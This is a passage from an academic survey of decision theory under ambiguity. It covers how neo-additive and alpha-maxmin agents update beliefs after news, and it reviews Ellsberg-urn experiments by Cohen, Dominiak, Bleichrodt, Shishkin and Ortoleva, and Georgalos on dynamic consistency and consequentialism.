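Economists call the corresponding capacity neo-additive. Eichberger and colleagues showed that all three rules they compare preserve this form. In their formulas, alpha is the weight on the best case. The table converts these formulas to the convention used here, with k = (1 − d) × r(E). In the last column, r gives the probabilities for an urn with 30 balls of each colour, d = 1/4, alpha = 3/4, and E is "not yellow".

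| Rule | d after E | alpha after E | Value of a bet on red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized Bayes | d / (k + d) | alpha | 5/12 |
| Dempster-Shafer | d × alpha / (k + d × alpha) | 1 | 4/11 |
| Optimistic | d × (1 − alpha) / [k + d × (1 − alpha)] | 0 | 5/9 |

Updating every prior in P gives a set of the same kind, with the value of d shown in the first row. The generalized Bayes rule is therefore the case of the second theorem in which the weight stays fixed. The Dempster-Shafer rule changes both the set and the weight. If more than two states remain, no alpha(E) on the set of updated priors reproduces the Dempster-Shafer ranking, unless the agent was fully pessimistic before the event.

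For this type of agent, the conflict between C-dynamic consistency and updating P with a fixed alpha disappears. Let x be the conditional value of f, and consider the act that pays f inside E and a constant act with utility x outside it. Since x lies between the worst and best payoffs of f inside E, the payoff outside E changes neither extreme. C-dynamic consistency therefore requires

x = (1 − d) × [r(E) × EU(f, r given E) + (1 − r(E)) × x] + d × [alpha × worst payoff in E + (1 − alpha) × best payoff in E].

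Solving for x gives the generalized Bayes value. In Ellsberg's urn, where the agent knows the number of red balls, P does not have this form and the two methods give different values.

Eichberger, Grant and Lefort (2009), in *Neo-additive capacities and updating*, show that if a Choquet agent satisfies Pires's axiom for all acts, not just those with two outcomes, its capacity must be a linear transformation of a probability for every event that is neither null nor certain. This class is only slightly larger than the neo-additive one. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2012), in *When is ambiguity–attitude constant?*, study generalized Bayesian updating for Choquet agents whose capacity averages a convex capacity and its optimistic counterpart. They find that the agent's attitude stays the same after every possible event if and only if the capacity is neo-additive. A modeller who wants a Choquet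 agent to have a fixed attitude and satisfy C-dynamic consistency therefore has little choice about the agent's beliefs.

### Updating what the agent is sure of first

The second theorem uses no objective preference after the event E, but the same result follows in two steps if the agent has one. First, as Ghirardato and colleagues proved, dynamic consistency between the objective preferences before and after E makes the later one unanimity among the updated priors. Second, security-potential dominance, applied to the objective preference and the forced choices after E, makes those choices alpha-maxmin over the updated priors. An observer needs more data to test these axioms than to test those of the second theorem.

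The method has the advantage of working for any update rule that gives the objective preference a Bewley representation after E, with some set of priors D. If the subjective preference is invariant biseparable, caution and consistency make it maxmin over D, and security-potential dominance makes it alpha-maxmin over D. The rule for revising priors can therefore be studied separately from the rule for forced choices. Suppose that after "not yellow" the agent keeps only the priors that gave the announcement at least half of the highest likelihood. The probabilities of red and black then both range from 1/3 to 2/3, so the agent is indifferent between betting on red and on black, whatever its weight alpha. With a stricter threshold, it bets on black for any alpha.

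The method also covers agents that do not fully accept the news. Kovach (2021), in *Conservative Updating*, describes someone who favours coal but concedes that alternative energy would be better if climate change is occurring. After learning of the scientific consensus that it is, a dynamically consistent agent would switch to alternative energy, but a conservative one may stay with coal. But Kovach finds it absurd for someone who already favoured alternative energy to switch to coal on this news. His axiom, dynamic conservatism, says that if the agent weakly prefers both f and fEg to g before learning E, then it weakly prefers f to g afterwards. If both earlier preferences are strict, so is the later one. An agent with one prior satisfies this axiom exactly when its later belief is a weighted average of the prior and its Bayesian update, where the weights may depend on the event.

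For an agent with several priors, Kovach applies the same condition to the objective preference. The updated set of priors must lie within the set of all averages of the original priors and their Bayesian updates. It need not fill that set, so the agent may drop priors. But an agent that started with one prior may end up with several. For example, someone certain that the urn holds 30 balls of each colour, but unsure whether to believe the announcement "not yellow", could end up with priors that give red any probability from 1/3 to 1/2.

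Kovach leaves open how the agent chooses when forced to, but notes that adding the axioms of Gilboa and colleagues or those of Frick and colleagues gives maxmin or alpha-maxmin. The agent's attitude to ambiguity matters in one of his examples, where a signal may or may not be informative about a state that has probability 3/5. If the agent takes in the signal fully under each prior, the updated probability ranges from 3/5 to 4/5 after good news and from 2/5 to 3/5 after bad news. A maxmin agent therefore never values a bet on the state more after the signal than before it, and a maxmax agent never values it less.

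In Ellsberg's urn, suppose the agent's updated set contains every average that gives weight w to an original prior and 1 − w to an updated one. After "not yellow", red ranges from 1/3 to 1 − 2w/3, and black still ranges from 0 to 2/3. A bet on red is now worth more than a bet on black by

1/3 − (1 − alpha) × 2w/3.

The attitude no longer cancels out, because the agent still gives yellow some probability. With alpha = 1/4 and w = 3/4, for example, the agent bets on black. It also values red-or-yellow above red, although the announcement has ruled out yellow. This violates consequentialism, so the intertemporal axiom excludes such an agent, and only the two-step method can describe this agent.

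### Different sets for the worst and best cases

The linear aggregation lemma does not require m and M to come from the same set of priors. Frick and colleagues use this to cover an objective preference of the form

f is objectively at least as good as g exactly when the minimum of EU(f, p) over P1 is at least the maximum of EU(g, p) over P2,

where P1 and P2 have at least one prior in common. Miyashita and Nakamura (2021), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, study preferences of this kind, as do Echenique, Pomatto and Vinson. The agent compares the worst case of one act with the best case of the other, without noticing that the same composition of the urn determines both. If P1 and P2 both contain every composition, it is not sure that red-or-black is better than black alone. The first could win with probability as low as 1/3 and the second with probability as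 high as 2/3, although in every single urn the first is more likely to win.

Security-potential dominance then gives forced choices with the value

V(f) = alpha × [min of EU(f, p) over P1] + (1 − alpha) × [max of EU(f, p) over P2].

Unlike ordinary alpha-maxmin, this formula can describe the earlier investors with different attitudes to foreign and home stock markets. The agent's aversion to ambiguity about an event is alpha times the gap between its highest and lowest probability in P1, minus (1 − alpha) times the same gap in P2. Suppose alpha is 1/2. If the gaps for a rise abroad are 0.4 in P1 and 0.2 in P2, the investor's aversion is 0.1. If the gaps for a rise at home are 0.1 and 0.3, it is −0.1, so the investor is attracted to the ambiguity. The objective preference determines both sets, and the forced choices then determine the weight unless the agent can rank everything objectively.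 Forced choices alone do not identify the sets or the weight.

With the intertemporal axiom, the agent again applies Bayes' rule to every prior in each set and then takes a weighted average with some weight alpha(E). The one-step axiom has an advantage over the two-step method because it does not require the objective preference to have a dynamically consistent update. It also applies to models that do not use sets of priors for the two extremes. In one such model, the agent can evaluate only simple acts. The lower value of any other act is the value of the best simple act that never yields more, and its upper value is the value of the worst simple act that never yields less.

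*Unanimity of two selves in decision making* (Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, 2024), the revised version of *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, derives the same formula with a weaker link between the objective and subjective preferences. The objective preference puts f above g exactly when f has the higher minimum over one set and the higher maximum over another. The only axiom linking the two is that the subjective preference, which describes forced choices, respects every strict objective preference. If the subjective preference is invariant biseparable, it must be represented by a weighted average of the minimum and the maximum, and the weight is unique unless the objective preference is complete.

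The simpler link has a drawback, because the objective preference now contains what security-potential dominance had added. In the urn, Bardier and colleagues' agent counts red-or-yellow as objectively better than black, even though black would be the better bet with 60 black balls. This ranking is lost when each bet is mixed equally with black. Red-or-yellow becomes a bet that wins with probability 1/2 whatever the composition, and the agent cannot rank that bet against black, which has a worse worst case and a better best case. The objective preference therefore violates full independence, which makes it harder to read as a record of what the agent could prove to others, since such a record should satisfy full independence. Bardier and colleagues instead describe it as a sufficiently strong conviction that both an optimistic and a pessimistic self share.

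### What must an observer know?

All these theorems need the objective preference as data, and the experiments on hesitation show that it is hard to elicit. Frick and colleagues show that comparisons between acts with at most two outcomes are enough, unless alpha is 1/2. These comparisons reveal the lowest and highest probability of every event, and one forced choice then gives alpha. For example, suppose the agent is sure that a known 2/3 chance is at least as good as a bet on black, but is not sure of this for any smaller chance. Suppose also that it is never sure that the bet is at least as good as a known positive chance, however small. Then the lowest probability of black is 0 and the highest is 2/3. If the agent values the bet at 1/6, alpha is 3/4. Only one P fits that alpha and the agent's other forced choices. Hartmann's axioms need no objective data, but they take alpha as given.

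The exception at 1/2 matters for updating. The earlier set of priors, which runs in a straight line from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), gives every event the same lowest and highest probability as the set of all distributions that respect the same limits on each state's probability. With alpha = 1/2, both sets also produce the forced choices of someone with the single prior (0.3, 0.45, 0.25). But after the agent learns that the state is 2 or 3, the probability of state 2 is between 0.6 and 2/3 under the first set, and between 1/2 and 3/4 under the second. Before the agent learns this, only objective comparisons between acts with three outcomes can distinguish the two sets.

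Because alpha(E) is free, the theory also predicts less than it would with a fixed weight. After "not yellow", a bet on red may be worth anything from 1/3 to 1. If the agent finds the bet as good as a known 1/2 chance, its weight after this event is 3/4, and it must value a bet on black at 1/6. But that choice does not determine how the agent would choose after "not black". Although the two announcements are mirror images, the theorem permits an agent to be cautious after one and adventurous after the other.

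The condition for a fixed weight removes this freedom, but it also rules out the changes of attitude after surprising news that Frick and colleagues wanted to allow. Without the condition, even an agent that plans ahead must predict its own later weight. The agent can be certain that it will bet on red and not on black if it hears "not yellow". But if someone then offers it a known 1/2 chance in place of the bet on red, it will accept only if its weight has risen to 3/4 or more.

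## Which of these axioms do people obey in experiments?

After "not yellow", a maxmin agent who considers every composition of Ellsberg's urn possible bets on red if it updates every prior, and on black if it keeps only the maximum likelihood priors. Cohen, Gilboa and colleagues (2000), in *An experimental study of updating ambiguous beliefs*, put this choice to 106 economics students, with a hypothetical prize of 1,000 French francs. The students first answered Ellsberg's two questions. They then chose between red and black again, after hearing that someone had drawn a ball and that it was not yellow. (Their urn held blue balls in place of black ones.)

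Seventy students made the common choices in Ellsberg's problem. After the news, 42 of them chose red, 17 chose black, and 11 were indifferent or could not decide. Cohen and colleagues add six other students whose answers also implied several priors. Of these 76 students, 55% made the choice predicted by updating every prior, and 29% made the choice predicted by maximum likelihood updating.

The result counts against maximum likelihood updating as a general description, but it is weaker evidence that people update every prior, because other rules predict the same bet. When yellow pays nothing, someone who sticks to an earlier plan or follows the optimistic rule also bets on red. An agent who shrinks P less than a quarter of the way towards the most likely prior does the same if P contains every composition.

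The 17 students who chose black don't clearly violate Pires's axiom either. An agent who thinks the urn holds between 27 and 54 black balls makes both of Ellsberg's common choices. After updating every prior, though, the agent values a bet on black at 27/57 and a bet on red at only 30/84. An experimenter would have to measure the set of priors to tell a violation of the axiom from an unexpected set.

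### Plans against remaining outcomes

Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009), in *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, added the question that Cohen and colleagues had left out. Their 90 subjects chose between red and black, and between red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow. They made each choice before the draw and also on the condition that the ball was not yellow. (The colours here are the running example's, not the experiment's.) Each winning bet paid €4. A subject who obeys consequentialism bets on the same colour in both conditional questions, and a dynamically consistent one repeats the earlier choices, so no one who makes Ellsberg's common choices can do both.

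Dominiak and colleagues dropped six subjects who said they had no real preference in at least one question. Of the 84 who remained, 46 made Ellsberg's common choices. After the news, 35 of these 46 obeyed consequentialism but not dynamic consistency, six obeyed dynamic consistency but not consequentialism, and five violated both. If they had chosen at random, about half would have obeyed consequentialism and a quarter dynamic consistency. Of the 35, 29 bet on red both times, as updating every prior predicts, and six bet on black.

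The payment procedure complicates both findings. If the ball drawn for a conditional question was yellow, the experimenters kept drawing until they got another colour. "Not yellow" was therefore certain to come true whatever the urn's composition, so it gave no evidence about that composition, as Dominiak and colleagues accept. A subject who updated by maximum likelihood had no reason to drop any prior. The redrawing also made the conditional bets new bets on a separate draw, in which a yellow ball never counted. A maxmin agent would choose red in both of these bets without updating anything or abandoning a plan.

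In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (2020), Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues had 157 subjects bet on the colour of a card actually drawn from a bag of 200 numbered cards. Of these, 66 were red and the other 134 were blue or yellow, in an unknown proportion that was the same for odd and even numbers. Subjects chose a colour to bet on if the card was odd and a colour to bet on if it was even. After learning whether the card was odd or even, they chose a colour again.

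Betting on blue for odd cards and yellow for even ones wins with a known chance of 67/200, because any shortage of blue is offset by extra yellow. Betting on red for both wins with a chance of 66/200. Once the subject hears "odd", only the bet on blue remains, so yellow no longer offsets a shortage of blue. An ambiguity-averse subject then switches to red if they ignore what can no longer happen, but stays with blue if they stick to the plan.

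Only 22 of the 51 ambiguity-averse subjects initially chose such a hedge. Seventeen of the 22 switched to red after the news, and four kept to their plan. The table gives the violation rates for all ambiguity-averse subjects in the two experiments.

| | Violated dynamic consistency | Violated consequentialism |
|---|---|---|
| Dominiak and colleagues | 87% | 24% |
| Bleichrodt and colleagues | 47% | 26% |

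Much of the difference in the first column comes from subjects who chose red for both odd and even cards and stayed with red. They satisfied both conditions but had a slightly lower chance of winning. Bleichrodt and colleagues suspect a mental shortcut, since the mistake cost about five cents. A maxmin agent would also make these choices if its set of priors were rectangular for odd and even. Such a set lets the proportion of blue differ between odd and even cards, which makes the hedge useless. But the subjects did not know that any news was coming, so they had no reason to enlarge their set. If one does not count these choices as dynamically consistent, the share of ambiguity-averse subjects who obeyed dynamic consistency falls to 17.6%.

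Neither experiment assumes the maxmin form, so a failure of that form cannot explain the reversals. The test of consequentialism is less reliable in the second experiment, because Bleichrodt and colleagues compared the choice after the news with a choice from another bag, which a different person had filled. A subject who distrusted one of the two people could fail the test for that reason alone.

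Pires's axiom restricts only comparisons with a constant act, so the reversals do not violate it. An experimenter could test the axiom by finding the known chance x of winning that a subject considers as good as a bet on red after learning that the ball is not yellow. If the subject obeys the axiom, then before the draw they should be indifferent between x and a bet on red that also gives them the chance x of winning if the ball is yellow.

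### Is a common violation a defence?

These figures are useful for predicting behaviour, but they do little to resolve the disagreement between Siniscalchi and his critics about whether such choices are rational. Siniscalchi's defence depends on people endorsing both rankings after reflection, and subjects in neither experiment were shown the conflict in their answers and asked whether they wanted to change one.

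Dominiak and colleagues have some indirect evidence. They asked subjects how strongly they liked each option they chose. Subjects who obeyed both conditions lost less confidence between the first two questions and the last two. Dominiak and colleagues suggest that people are surer of choices they know how to justify. But the first choices of all 21 subjects in that group fit a single prior, so these subjects may simply have found the questions easier.

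It also matters whether people foresee their reversals. The subjects in Bleichrodt and colleagues' experiment could not, because they did not expect a second choice. *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Georgalos, 2020) reports an experiment in which people knew they would choose twice, and fits models of different planning styles to their decisions. About half of the 58 subjects behaved like expected-utility maximisers. Most of the others were sophisticated planners of the kind Siniscalchi describes, a few were naive, and very few stuck to a plan they would no longer have chosen. This classification relies on an alpha-maxmin model of the subjects' preferences, so it could change under another model.

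*Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity* also sorts people into these types. One group was paid according to its decisions and another was not. A significant proportion of participants were not dynamically inconsistent, but these include sophisticated planners, whose rankings still change after the event. Naive behaviour was slightly more common without payment, which is a reason for some caution about Cohen and colleagues' use of hypothetical prizes.

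### News that may be false

In *Ambiguous Information and Dilation* (2019), Shishkin and Ortoleva tested 91 Princeton students for dilation, in which a range of probabilities widens whatever is announced. The students valued a $20 bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 balls of each of two colours. They then valued a similar bet after a message naming the colour drawn. A chip from a second container, whose composition the students did not know, determined whether the message was true or false.

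Suppose a student thinks the message is true with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. After either message, the probability of each colour could be as low as 0.2, so a maxmin agent who valued the bet as a 1/2 chance of the prize now values it as a 1/5 chance. Maximum likelihood updating gives the same result, as in the earlier example with a coin and the urn. An agent who prefers ambiguity should value the bet more after the message than before it.

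Shishkin and Ortoleva excluded two students who gave clearly inferior answers. Of the 35 ambiguity-averse students, 57% did not change their valuation, 31% lowered it and 11% raised it. Only 37% would pay to avoid the message. Of the 17 who liked ambiguity, 59% raised their valuation, and the group's average increase was $2.20.

The results for ambiguity-averse students count against both maxmin rules only if these students were unsure how often the message was true. Shishkin and Ortoleva inferred this from a separate question about an urn of unknown composition. They did not ask the students beforehand about a bet that pays a constant amount if the other message arrives, which is the comparison in Pires's axiom. A student who treated the message as equally likely to be true or false would satisfy the axiom and keep the same valuation.

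Three other explanations are possible.

- The students may carry out a plan, as under Hanany and Klibanoff's rules. Betting on the same colour whatever the message says wins with a known 1/2 chance, so the message changes nothing. But this fits badly with the urn experiments, where few ambiguity-averse subjects kept to their plans.
- They may follow Tang's rule, which gives each colour a probability of 1/2 after either message. That would explain the ambiguity-averse students, but a single distribution gives those who like ambiguity no reason to value the bet more.
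- They may update every prior but ignore news that can only hurt them. Shishkin and Ortoleva made everyone click to acknowledge the message, and many students did react to it, so they did not overlook messages in general.

When the first urn also had an unknown composition, 34% of the ambiguity-averse students valued the bet more highly after the message, and 59% of those who liked ambiguity valued it less. This doesn't contradict either maxmin rule, because a message can also reduce ambiguity. For example, if the priors that make red likely are exactly those that make messages unreliable, the message "red" can bring the probability of red to 1/2 under every prior.

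### A contest between models

Georgalos (2019), in *An Experimental Test of the Predictive Power of Dynamic Ambiguity Models*, compared complete models instead of single axioms, with data he later used to classify planners. A transparent blower kept 20 balls of three colours in motion, so subjects could see the balls but not count them. In each of 60 problems, a subject divided tokens among the colours, learned that one colour had been ruled out, and divided the remaining tokens again. Georgalos estimated each model from a subject's choices in 45 problems and used it to predict the choices in the other 15.

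A version of prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities, predicted best for 29% of subjects, and Choquet expected utility with the generalized Bayes rule predicted best for 28%. Maxmin was best for 10% and alpha-maxmin for 5%. However, maxmin and alpha-maxmin both had lower average prediction errors than prospect theory, and the differences between models were small compared with those between subjects.

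The models with several priors may have ranked low more because Georgalos restricted their sets of priors than because they judge acts by their worst case. He allowed these models only sets defined by a minimum probability for each colour, while the Choquet model could also have separate minimums for pairs of colours. His average estimated capacity is convex, so an agent with that capacity is also a maxmin agent. Convexity also means that the generalized Bayes rule gives each remaining colour the lowest probability that any prior in the core assigns it after updating. The successful Choquet model is therefore close to a maxmin model with a more flexible set.

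Georgalos's comparison of models also cannot distinguish between the two maxmin rules, because they make the same predictions for the sets he used. He left out every model that assumes dynamic consistency, because 72% of the divisions changed by at least one token after the news. Some of these changes must be noise, since only 41% of the divisions changed by three tokens or more, and about half of the subjects later turned out to behave like expected-utility maximisers, who should not change their division at all.

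### Does the weight on the worst case change?

Frick and colleagues let the weight on the worst case after an event, alpha(E), differ from the earlier alpha, and some of these data bear on whether it does. In Shishkin and Ortoleva's experiment with the 50-50 urn, the possible probabilities of each colour after a message are centred on 1/2. An alpha-maxmin agent who updates every prior therefore keeps the same valuation only if the weight after the message is exactly 1/2. Most of the ambiguity-averse students would then have had a weight above 1/2 before the message and 1/2 after it, which is consistent with intertemporal security-potential dominance but not with a fixed weight. However, a student who felt no ambiguity about the message would give the same answers with any weight, so an experimenter would also need to ask which comparisons the student was sure of.

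Other experiments suggest that attitudes to ambiguity carry over, at least in part, to how people react to news. Epstein and Halevy (2023), in *Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, found that people depart further from Bayes' rule when they do not know how accurate a signal is, and that their attitudes to ambiguity about the signal are related to their attitudes to uncertainty before it. Kellner, Le Quement and Riener (2022), in *Reacting to ambiguous messages*, also found that subjects' reactions depended on their attitude to ambiguity. But subjects reacted similarly when the reliability of the messages depended on a lottery with known odds, so part of the reaction may come from the difficulty of combining probabilities in two stages.

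Georgalos's comparison is a more direct test, although he did not design it as one. Among the models with neo-additive capacities, the generalized Bayes rule, which keeps the weight fixed, predicted best for 24% of subjects. The Dempster-Shafer rule, which moves the weight to 1, predicted best for 29%, and the optimistic rule, which moves it to 0, predicted best for 21%. Expected utility predicted best for the other 26%. With 58 subjects, the gap between the generalized Bayes and Dempster-Shafer rules is about three people. Georgalos did not fit a model in which the weight could take any value after the news, as Frick and colleagues' theorem allows.
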